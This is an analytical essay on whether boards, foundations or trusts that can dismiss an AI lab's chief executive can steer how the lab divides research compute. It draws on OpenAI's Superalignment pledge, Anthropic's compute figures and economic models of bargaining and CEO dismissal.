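# Why the power to fire a CEO cannot steer an AI lab's research portfolio

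## The claim and the bodies it concerns

Some of the companies that build the most advanced AI models answer, in part, to a body meant to keep them to a public mission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation in this role, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust that elects most of its directors. Such a body can usually change who runs the company, but it is much less clear that it can change what the company's researchers work on. There is an argument that it cannot, because dismissing a chief executive is too blunt and disruptive a way to decide how many chips or people a line of research receives.

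### Boards, parents and trusts

A company's board of directors has final authority over it. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive (CEO), who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Anthropic observed in a 2023 account of its own governance that all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law therefore push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

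A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a company beneath it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. Confino (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion without getting a seat on that board. Unlike investors in a company with an ordinary board, OpenAI's investors could not vote out board members whose decisions they disliked.

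OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced this one in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, of which the Foundation held 26% when the change took effect. The Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The two boards began with mostly the same members. Seven of the eight Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The Foundation has since given Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, a seat on the same terms.

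OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one too, and it kept that form when it went public; Anthropic (2026) announced the close of its first public sale of shares on November 20. The benefit stated in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but gives the public no way to hold them to it, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

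A mission-lock body is meant to fill that gap. It is any board, foundation or trust with legal powers meant to keep a company to a stated public purpose. These bodies have different powers, and the differences matter. Removal power lets a body dismiss a chief executive or a director. Appointment power lets it choose some or all of the directors. A release veto lets it stop or delay the release of a particular AI model. Budget control would go further, letting it decide how much money, staff or compute a line of work receives. OpenAI's account of its structure does not list budget control among the Foundation's special rights.

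### What a research portfolio contains

A lab's research portfolio is the set of projects it pursues and the share of its resources each one gets. Those resources are chiefly people and compute, which is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that researchers need to train, run and study AI models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that OpenAI had about 300 projects and a research staff of about 500. Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank the projects every one to two months, and the staff learn the priorities partly from how much compute each project gets.

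Compute is the largest expense. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Research compute was also the largest item at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose published accounts give firmer figures.

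Most of this spending produces nothing an outsider would notice. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. A director who follows the company's releases therefore sees the end product of roughly a tenth of its research compute.

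Long-horizon alignment research, which aims to make future, more capable AI systems do what people intend, is the part of the portfolio most exposed to product pressure. It has no near-term product use, but it competes for the same chips as work that does. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found this pressure even within safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to pursue it. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge, was mostly not ready for use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that bring quick commercial benefits over those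 that still need years of research.

That is a forecast from incentives, and the evidence on what labs do is mixed. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Chen disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, because a majority share can shrink and the long-term research Chen had in mind includes work on making models more capable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the forecast. It sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, and found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while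 problems with products already in use, such as bias, got less attention. But its alignment category includes the feedback training that improves products, and a count of papers does not measure compute. The result is evidence against the simpler claim that commercial pressure squeezes out every kind of alignment work, but it is little evidence about long-horizon work.

### The argument in four premises

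The argument runs as follows.

1. A mission-lock body's main powers are over who holds office.
2. Managers make the research portfolio through many small, frequent, expert decisions.
3. A threat of dismissal is credible only against large and visible failures.
4. Carrying out the threat is costly, sometimes to the very research that the body wanted to protect.

Therefore, removal power cannot steer the research portfolio.

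The argument starts with Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI. In November 2023, within a week of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman and then agreeing to take him back, Mowshowitz wrote that the board's only real power was to hire and fire the chief executive and choose the next board. He called this a critical flaw. Firing is a major escalation that costs money and damages reputations, he wrote, and a chief executive who knows this can make dismissal painful or bet that the board will not dare. His argument contains premises 3 and 4 in outline but not premise 2, because he was writing about control of the company as a whole. Extending the argument to the research portfolio needs its own support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) made a related judgement about Anthropic's trust, which looked to him like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

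Premise 1 uses the phrase "main powers" because "only powers" would be too strong for OpenAI's present arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, the Foundation also has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. The power to halt a release applies to what the research produces. A board can legally give orders about the research itself, but it depends on the chief executive to carry them out. If he stalls, the directors must again decide whether they are willing to dismiss him.

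Arithmetic partly supports premise 2. If Chen and Pachocki go through 300 projects six to twelve times a year, they make between 1,800 and 3,600 judgements a year about what deserves resources, and many of these depend on technical detail. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot follow them all, let alone correct them. No single judgement has to look like a betrayal of the mission, either. A team gets fewer chips than it asked for, or loses two people to a product launch, and each time there is an ordinary explanation.

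In premise 3, a threat is credible if its target believes that whoever makes it would carry it out, because doing so would be in their interest. Dismissing a chief executive does a board about as much harm when the offence is a cut of a few percentage points in alignment compute as when it is a grave deception. For the small offence, that harm outweighs anything the board could hope to gain. Both sides know this, so the threat of dismissal does not deter small cuts.

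As for premise 4, a dismissal can harm the company as well as the person dismissed. Employees can leave, and investors without votes can withhold money. Confino noted in 2023 that Microsoft could also withhold the computing resources behind OpenAI's technology. All of this affects alignment researchers, because they study the company's models on the company's chips. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its safety research depends on building frontier models, the most capable of their day, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. A dismissal over safety research can therefore leave the company unable to do that research if it badly damages the business.

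The four premises do not rule out influence through appointments. A body might choose directors who want long-horizon alignment research for its own sake, and through them a chief executive who wants the same, then leave the thousands of small decisions to the managers whom that chief executive appoints. This could work even if nobody believed a threat of removal. The conclusion is therefore limited to removal power, and a parallel conclusion about appointment power would need a separate argument.

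### What "cannot steer" could mean

The conclusion is ambiguous, and it is far more plausible on some readings than on others.

On one reading, the claim is that removal power has no influence at all, so the portfolio would look the same if the mission-lock body did not exist. This is hard to believe. An ordinary manager's authority also rests ultimately on the power to dismiss, and employees adjust their behavior in advance, so the manager can direct them without firing anyone. Mowshowitz himself allowed that boards often use this leverage to take charge of major decisions. A new chief executive can also appoint new heads of research, who may rank the same 300 projects quite differently. These points show that removal power has some influence, but they don't answer the more serious versions of the argument.

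A more modest reading is that removal power gives *no fine control*. A body may push a lab in a general direction, for instance by getting its leaders to promise more work on alignment, and still be unable to set how much any given project receives. By Epoch AI's figure, one percentage point of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was worth about $50 million, which is a large sum for a single research team but one a board could easily miss. Refuting this reading would require a case in which the prospect of dismissal moved a definite amount of staff or compute to a chosen line of work and kept it there.

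The conclusion could also mean *no control without unacceptable losses*. On this reading, the body could force the change if it were prepared to lose enough people, money or time, but the losses would outweigh the gain when judged by the mission. This is harder to test, because which losses are acceptable depends on the stakes. Directors who believe their company is about to do grave harm might reasonably accept losses that would be absurd if the aim were only to get an alignment team a few more chips.

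The two claims worth testing are that the power to fire a chief executive gives no fine control over research, and that it gives no control without doing unacceptable harm. Either could be true without the other. If a lab reported to its mission-lock body every month exactly how much compute each project had used, the directors could see small changes, but dismissing the chief executive over one of them might still wreck the company. If instead the chief executive were easy to replace and no employee or investor much minded, dismissal would do little harm, but the directors would still have no good way of telling which of several thousand decisions had gone wrong.

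## How an AI lab decides what its researchers work on

The evidence so far for Premise 2, that managers make the research portfolio through many small, frequent, expert decisions, is how often OpenAI's research chiefs rank their projects. But a ranking matters only because projects receive chips based on it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), a Fortune magazine investigation, gives the fullest public account of how OpenAI allocated its chips in 2023 and early 2024.

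### From the company's chips to a team's experiments

Research gets only the chips that customers are not using. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, the request uses hardware that could have run an experiment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* described a video in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research. A popular product can therefore reduce the computing power available for research even if no one has decided that research matters less.

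OpenAI allocates chips to each research team through a compute budget that it reassesses every quarter. For new projects that come up between budget meetings, researchers can request "flex" compute beyond their team's allocation. Senior executives grant or refuse these requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the answers to the team that Kahn investigated. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

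To answer a flex request well, an executive has to know whether the experiment is promising, whether a smaller version would be enough, and which other project would lose the chips. A director would not normally hear of the request, because the quarterly total shows only what a team used, not what it asked for.

A team's share of compute also depends on who asks for it. Kahn's sources said that only one member of the team, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had enough political capital inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. If they were right, a team's share can change because one person leaves or falls out of favour, even if nobody has changed their mind about the research.

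Anthropic's alignment researchers also depend on the company's ordinary budget. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a separate fund, backed by company shares, for purposes such as large donations to nonprofits. Safety research stays inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. That commercial value should help researchers requesting chips, though less for long-horizon work.

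### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented test of this process began in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team for long-horizon alignment research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Along the way, it would train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods could catch them. All of this work required a lot of chips.

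Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who had been head of alignment. Sutskever also sat on the nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive, so one of the directors knew firsthand what the team needed.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). The actual amount depended on how one read OpenAI's promise.

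The words "to date" tie the pledge to the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 1,000 units, so that the pledge covered 200 units, or 20% of the company's capacity. Once capacity reaches 5,000 units, the same 200 are only 4%, although OpenAI has kept its word. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, and its readers could easily have thought that chips bought in later years would count as well. Under that reading, the team would be entitled to 1,000 units once capacity reached 5,000.

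Growth on that scale does not take long. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year. If capacity grew at the same rate, it would pass 5,000 units after about a year and a half and reach 27,000 after three years, when 200 units would be less than 1% of the total. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, but OpenAI's capacity was growing fast too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the company used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share the year before.

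The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the example of 1,000 units, with 1% as the early figure in the last case, the team would have the use of these amounts:

| What the pledge meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
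|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Most of it in the last year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 200 |

The pledge is four times as large under the first interpretation as under either of the others. The last would have made it almost impossible to enforce, because nobody could have shown that OpenAI was behind until the fourth year, after twelve quarterly budgets.

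It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to a particular team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have argued that their work counted towards the 20%. It could not fairly have counted all its safety work, since the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

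### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests even though its total was far below the promised level. The team did publish some research, including experiments, released in December 2023, in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one source said the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

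All of these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and because departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike supported part of the account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months.

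The evidence is weaker for the period before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the dismissal failed, but another said it had affected the team from the beginning. Kahn gave no dates for the refused requests, so most of them may have come later. His account also doesn't show how often other teams got what they asked for. Chips were scarce throughout the company, so a team could have had most of its requests refused without being singled out.

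Even if the shortage began in July, the board would have had little to act on by November. OpenAI could have gone through only one or two quarterly budgets by then. A team getting 1% of the compute would have been either badly short or exactly on schedule, depending on how the pledge is interpreted. No published account gives the percentage the team actually received.

Sutskever's seat on the board makes the case more informative, but its implications depend on which source is right about when the trouble began. If the team was short of chips from the start, then a director with inside knowledge, a senior post and a vote on the chief executive's future still could not get it the chips it needed. That would strongly support premise 2. If the serious trouble began only after he lost his influence, he had probably been protecting the team until then. But the sources attribute that protection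 to his standing among the executives, which an outside director with the same vote would not have had.

### What labs publish about the split

Directors may see internal figures that outsiders never do. Few figures are public, and most do not separate safety research from other research. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and development and for inference (running finished models). Research and development includes both alignment experiments and attempts to build stronger models.

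In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and research led by AI took about 12%.

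Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% measure different things. OpenAI's figure was a promise about a fixed stock of compute, whereas Anthropic's is an estimate of the research compute actually used. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not measure the company's whole effort. This is a fair point about work that mostly needs people's time, but it applies less well to a programme like Superalignment's, which depended on large-scale computation.

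Six percent of Anthropic's research compute is a lot of money. By one estimate, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025. If that proportion still held, safety work would have used roughly $360 million of compute in the quarter, not far below the $433 million the company spent on all its compute in 2023. The proportion may well have changed, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, a line of work can get a small share of a lab's compute and have far more than it had a few years earlier. Whether that is enough depends partly on what the researchers study, since experiments on the newest models tend to cost more as the models grow.

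The 6% covers all kinds of safety work in a single week. On its own, it does not show how much went to long-horizon alignment research rather than, for example, safeguards for products already on sale, or whether the share was rising or falling.

Sorting compute into categories is difficult. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that companies log every computing job, classify it as work on capabilities (making models more powerful) or as something else, and publish the totals. The proposal needed a separate supplement to define which research counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen argued that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check the kind of change they had in mind, a fall in capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% (both figures are illustrative,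 not data from a real lab). For a line of work that gets only a few per cent of compute, an error of that size could hide a severe cut.

Even less information is available about staff. Anthropic has stated that hundreds of its people work on safeguarding against AI's risks, but calculating their share of staff would require a total, and the figure does not separate researchers from, for example, people who investigate misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five aims, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's mission-lock body. The foreword describes outcomes, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found in widely used software with Claude's help. Anthropic's web page about the report, *Public Benefit Report*, lists the five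 aims but gives no figures for compute or staff.

No leading lab appears to publish regular figures on how it divides compute and staff among training, products and safety research. OpenAI does not seem to have released even a one-week figure like Anthropic's, and it has never disclosed what the Superalignment team received. People outside these companies can only guess how much they spend on long-horizon alignment research.

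Anthropic's figures also suggest that premise 2 may need updating. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Some of the small choices that make up a research programme are therefore passing from managers and researchers to software, which puts them even further from a board's control. Managers also have a new and quite large decision to make about how much compute the AI may use for research.

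### Decisions large enough for a board

A few decisions matter far more than the rest, so counting decisions can mislead. Founding a team and promising it a fifth of the company's compute could outweigh hundreds of flex requests, and a board needs no technical training to notice it. A board that cared about long-horizon alignment research could leave the 300 projects alone and reserve a few decisions for itself, such as whether the lab has a team for this work, who leads it, and whether anyone may close it. Boards of ordinary companies similarly decide on mergers and new factories without trying to run the production line.

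The objection is a good one, and premise 2 must be weakened to meet it, because managers also shape the portfolio through large decisions. But the Superalignment case suggests that a large decision achieves little if the small ones do not follow it. Founding the team was about as large and visible as a research decision can be, with a stated percentage, a period of years, and a director helping to lead the work. The executives who set the quarterly budget and answered flex requests could still leave the team far short of 20% without announcing that they were abandoning anything.

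That doesn't settle the matter against boards, for two reasons. The pledge was a company announcement, and neither the announcement nor Kahn's account mentions an order from the board behind it. It was also badly specified. A board could have fixed the amount, the schedule and the recipient, and executives would have found such an order much harder to wear down. (Making a minimum share enforceable is a separate problem.)

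The decision to close a team can also be hard to judge. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, it said that it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them separate, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Critics took this as a sign that the company wasn't serious about safety, but there can be good reasons to put alignment researchers next to the people who build the models. A director voting on the closure would have had to decide whether it ended a research programme or improved it, which again takes expert judgement. A rule against closing the team would not have guaranteed it any chips, because executives could have kept the team of about 25 people and gone on refusing its requests.

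Directors who watched totals could notice a large cut to safety work but miss changes within the total. If a board received Anthropic's safety figure every quarter, it could see a fall from 6% to 3% without understanding the experiments, and it would have much less need to keep up with the thousands of decisions behind the figure. But managers decide what counts as safety work. Suppose long-horizon research and product safeguards each get 3% of the compute. If managers cut the first to 1% and raise the second to 5%, the board still sees 6%. It could ask for the finer breakdown, but then it would have to judge for itself which experiments belong under which heading, or trust the managers who sorted them.

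## What a threat of dismissal can and cannot enforce

Suppose directors do receive a detailed quarterly breakdown of compute, and it shows long-horizon alignment research getting less than they want. If they can only threaten to dismiss the chief executive, how much compute they can recover for that research depends on how much they would lose by doing so. A small model makes this relation exact, using made-up numbers for illustration.

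### A bargain over one number

A mission-lock body wants 20% of research compute to go to long-horizon alignment work, while the chief executive would prefer 2%. If the actual share is *s* per cent, the body's loss is (20 − *s*)². Squaring the shortfall makes large gaps matter far more than small ones. A gap of 2 points gives a loss of 4, and a gap of 10 points gives a loss of 100. The loss covers the whole period that the directors expect the gap to last.

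Dismissing the chief executive harms the body by an amount D, in the same units as its loss. D includes turmoil in the company, the risk that the attempt fails, and the chance that the successor is no better. The body dismisses the chief executive only if its loss is greater than D. The chief executive knows this and offers the lowest safe share, 20 − √D, at which the loss equals D. If the formula gives less than 2, the chief executive offers 2 because they don't want to go lower.

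| Cost of dismissal (D) | Largest gap the body tolerates | Share the chief executive offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 19% |
| 25 | 5 points | 15% |
| 100 | 10 points | 10% |
| 324 | 18 points | 2% |

When D is 324 or more, the threat does not change how the chief executive allocates compute. When D is 25, it raises the share from 2% to 15% without any dismissal. This large effect counts against the claim that removal power has no influence. The threat cannot close the remaining five-point gap, because the directors would lose more by dismissing the chief executive than by accepting the gap. Under Premise 3, a threat of dismissal is credible only against large and visible failures. In the model, a "large" failure is a gap of more than √D points, which could be very small at one company and very large at another.

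Directors can make a more convincing threat when they fear graver harm from a shortfall, and this matters as much as the cost of dismissal. If they come to think that every shortfall is four times as harmful, the gap they tolerate halves. At D = 100, the offer rises from 10% to 15%.

Uncertainty about the successor has the opposite effect. Suppose the body would lose 25 from turmoil alone, and the next chief executive is equally likely to want 20% or 2%. The body must then expect to lose a further 162, half of the 324 it would lose if the successor wanted 2%. This raises D to 187, so the present chief executive has to offer only 6.3%.

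*Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026) models a board that can watch internal candidates at work but learns about external ones only after hiring them. The board has less reason to study possible successors while the chief executive performs well, so it may know little about them if it suddenly needs one. A 2024 version of the paper also lets the chief executive sabotage the successor, which could make the chief executive harder to remove but could also backfire and lead to a dismissal. These results come from a model, not observations of companies, but they show how D can depend on the chief executive's own conduct.

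The argument so far assumes that the chief executive knows D exactly. If D is equally likely to be 25 or 100, an offer of 10% carries an even chance of dismissal, while 15% is safe. A cautious chief executive would offer 15%, so directors benefit from the uncertainty about D. They lose that advantage if they attempt a dismissal and have to reverse it, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

### What the total leaves open

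The model also assumes that the directors see the true share. If managers can add five points to the reported figure by relabelling other work, then at D = 25 the directors see 15% while the research gets 10%. Their real loss is 100, four times the loss they think they are tolerating. If the directors knew the reports were five points too high, they could correct for this by insisting on a reported 20%. Relabelling works only while they don't know how large it is, and being more willing to dismiss people would not help them find out.

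Even an honestly reported total doesn't show how the research is divided. Suppose the body wants equal shares for two alignment agendas, one studying what happens inside AI models and the other training AI systems to help people check other AI systems. If it sees only the total, 15% could mean 7.5% for each or all 15% for one.

Seeing the split helps the directors less than one might expect, because their loss from a wrong mix alone seldom exceeds D. Suppose they mind a misplaced point as much as a missing one, and add to their loss the square of the number of points that would have to move from one agenda to the other to make the two equal. With D still at 25, the chief executive could raise the total to 16%, for a loss of 16, and use up the remaining 9 by giving one agenda 11% and the other 5%, which leaves three points in the wrong place. The threat limits the directors' total loss, but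 the chief executive chooses how much of it comes from a low total and how much from an uneven split.

Directors may well care less about the mix than about the total, since alignment researchers disagree about which agenda is more promising. If directors give a wrong mix a tenth of the weight, the chief executive can close one agenda completely and make up for it by raising the total from 15% to about 15.7%. Directors who gave the mix full weight would not accept that. A threat of dismissal can protect an agenda from closure if the directors are confident that the agenda matters, but it cannot set the agenda's share.

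### Whoever makes the proposal has the advantage

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the same kind of bargain over public budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and proposes one that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

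A voter who would ideally spend $10 million, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept up to $12 million if the fallback is $8 million and up to $20 million if the fallback is zero. The proposer therefore gains as the fallback gets worse. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one.

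In an AI lab, the chief executive is the proposer and dismissal is the fallback. The same logic applies, although the chief executive wants a smaller alignment budget and the superintendent wants a larger school budget. At D = 100, a dismissal is as bad for the body as a ten-point gap, so it accepts a ten-point gap.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on Oregon school districts, which could raise a certain amount without asking voters. That amount depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Under the model, districts that had spent little in 1916 had a worse fallback and should now spend more, other things being equal. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the test when they published, so their article supports the logic of the bargain but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

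The superintendent has this advantage because no one else can propose a budget. If rivals could offer voters other budgets, competition would push the result towards what the median voter wants. Directors, unlike voters, can send a budget back and ask for another, but the second may be little better than the first unless someone other than the chief executive can draw up a workable alternative. Directors also face a problem that voters don't, because a chief executive can make dismissal more painful by winning the loyalty of staff and investors, while the superintendent cannot change the legal fallback.

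A more drastic power may not help either. Romer and Rosenthal argued that making public agencies justify their budgets from zero could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would approve large budgets to avoid ending a programme they valued. A moderate fallback would control spending better. For a lab, the fallback could be last year's alignment share, which would stay in force until the directors approved a new one.

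Romer and Rosenthal's first model had one vote and no uncertainty, while a board deals with its chief executive for years. Their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) took up uncertain turnout and repeated elections. Repetition gives directors a reason to fire a chief executive over a small shortfall, since one dismissal might discipline every later chief executive. But that benefit would have to outweigh the immediate damage, and later chief executives would have to believe that the directors were ready to do it again.

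### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

A board might also overrule the chief executive without dismissing anyone. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why a superior with that right may rarely use it. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

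In their model, a superior and a subordinate each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. A superior who has learned this picks the best project. A superior who hasn't does better by approving the subordinate's proposal than by choosing blindly, if their aims are not too far apart. Suppose directors understand one decision in ten, managers understand nine in ten, and the managers' preferred project is worth 60% as much to the directors as their own favourite. The directors get their own choice 10% of the time and approve the managers' choice 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, neither side knows enough and nothing happens. On average, the directors get about 59% of the best possible value, before counting the effort of learning. If they refused everything they did not understand, they would get 10%.

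Rubber-stamping can therefore be sensible. Aghion and Tirole argued that subordinates look harder for good projects when they don't expect to be overruled. If a research lab's directors intervened constantly, they might gain more control but end up with worse research.

One variant of Aghion and Tirole's model closely resembles the bargain over compute. The superior leaves decisions to the subordinate but can take back control at a high cost, and does so only if the subordinate's choice would cause a greater loss. Aghion and Tirole compared this to impeaching a president and noted that some of the cost may be a transfer rather than a waste, as when a company pays a departing executive. Severance pay is probably the easiest part of D to bear, since the lab keeps its research staff and chips.

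### How rarely boards dismiss chief executives

*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) found that ordinary companies fired about 2% of their chief executives each year from 1970 to 2006, which gives some idea of how reluctant boards are to do it. The data came from *Forbes* magazine's annual lists of executive pay, and Taylor used *Wall Street Journal* stories to decide which departures were firings. He used the data to estimate a model in which a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and decides whether to pay for a replacement.

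Taylor then calculated how costly a dismissal must seem to boards for the rate to be so low. The paper's abstract gives a figure of at least $200 million. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, Taylor gave an average of about $1.3 billion. Around $300 million of that was a real cost to the company, including severance pay, finding a successor and disruption. Taylor called the other $1 billion entrenchment, a cost borne by directors rather than shareholders, such as stress or the loss of a friend and business ally. In the model, removing entrenchment would raise the firing rate from 2% to 13% a year and shareholder value by 3%.

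Based on Epoch AI's estimate, each percentage point of OpenAI's research compute cost about $50 million in 2024. At that rate, $1.3 billion would pay for 26 points for a year, more than the 18 that separate the two sides in the compute model. The comparison is crude, because a mission-lock body should value alignment research by the harm it might prevent, not by the price of the chips. But directors who valued it only at cost would have little reason to dismiss anyone over it.

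Two of Taylor's findings, however, suggest that directors of a famous AI lab may have little such reluctance. Entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, perhaps because their directors have public reputations to protect, and it was lower after 1990 than before. Disruption would still be costly. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, put the cost of switching chief executives at 20% of the median company's annual earnings. Taylor also cautioned that some entrenchment might be worth having, because shareholders may accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive.

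A low firing rate does not by itself show that the threat of dismissal is weak. In the compute model, the board never dismisses the chief executive, whatever the value of D, because the chief executive always offers just enough to avoid dismissal. In Taylor's model, the board instead learns about the chief executive's ability, which the chief executive cannot simply choose to improve. That model measures how reluctant boards are to replace a poor chief executive, but it provides little evidence of how much the prospect of replacement changes a capable one's decisions.

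Counting firings also misses CEOs who leave under pressure. Boards rarely say openly that they have fired someone (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?*, 2022). Jenter and Lewellen's *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (2020) instead estimated that 38% to 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well, about twice the share that earlier researchers had classed as forced. Even the rate of supposedly voluntary departures rose from 6.8% a year among the best-performing companies to 13.7% among the worst.

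Dismissals have also become more common. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) tracked the 3,000 largest listed American companies and counted 48 forced departures in 2017 and a record 134 in 2024, or about 4.5% of the companies. It scores each departure on signs of pressure, such as short notice and a weak share price, so the totals involve some guesswork. But O’Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 101 departures of all kinds across the world's main share indices in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier.

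All this makes the threat of dismissal look stronger than Taylor's 2% suggests, but mainly as a deterrent to poor business results, which everyone can see and investors complain about. Even then, boards partly blame chief executives for conditions they don't control. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001 and found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives when the whole industry or market did badly. A fall in industry performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a forced departure by roughly half. A chief executive whose job depends partly on the market has less reason to worry about a few percentage points of compute for alignment.

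### Why ordinary managers can steer

A research lead's authority, like the board's, ultimately rests on the power to dismiss. Yet the lead can tell someone to drop an experiment this afternoon without mentioning anyone's job. Why is that power enough for the lead but not for the board?

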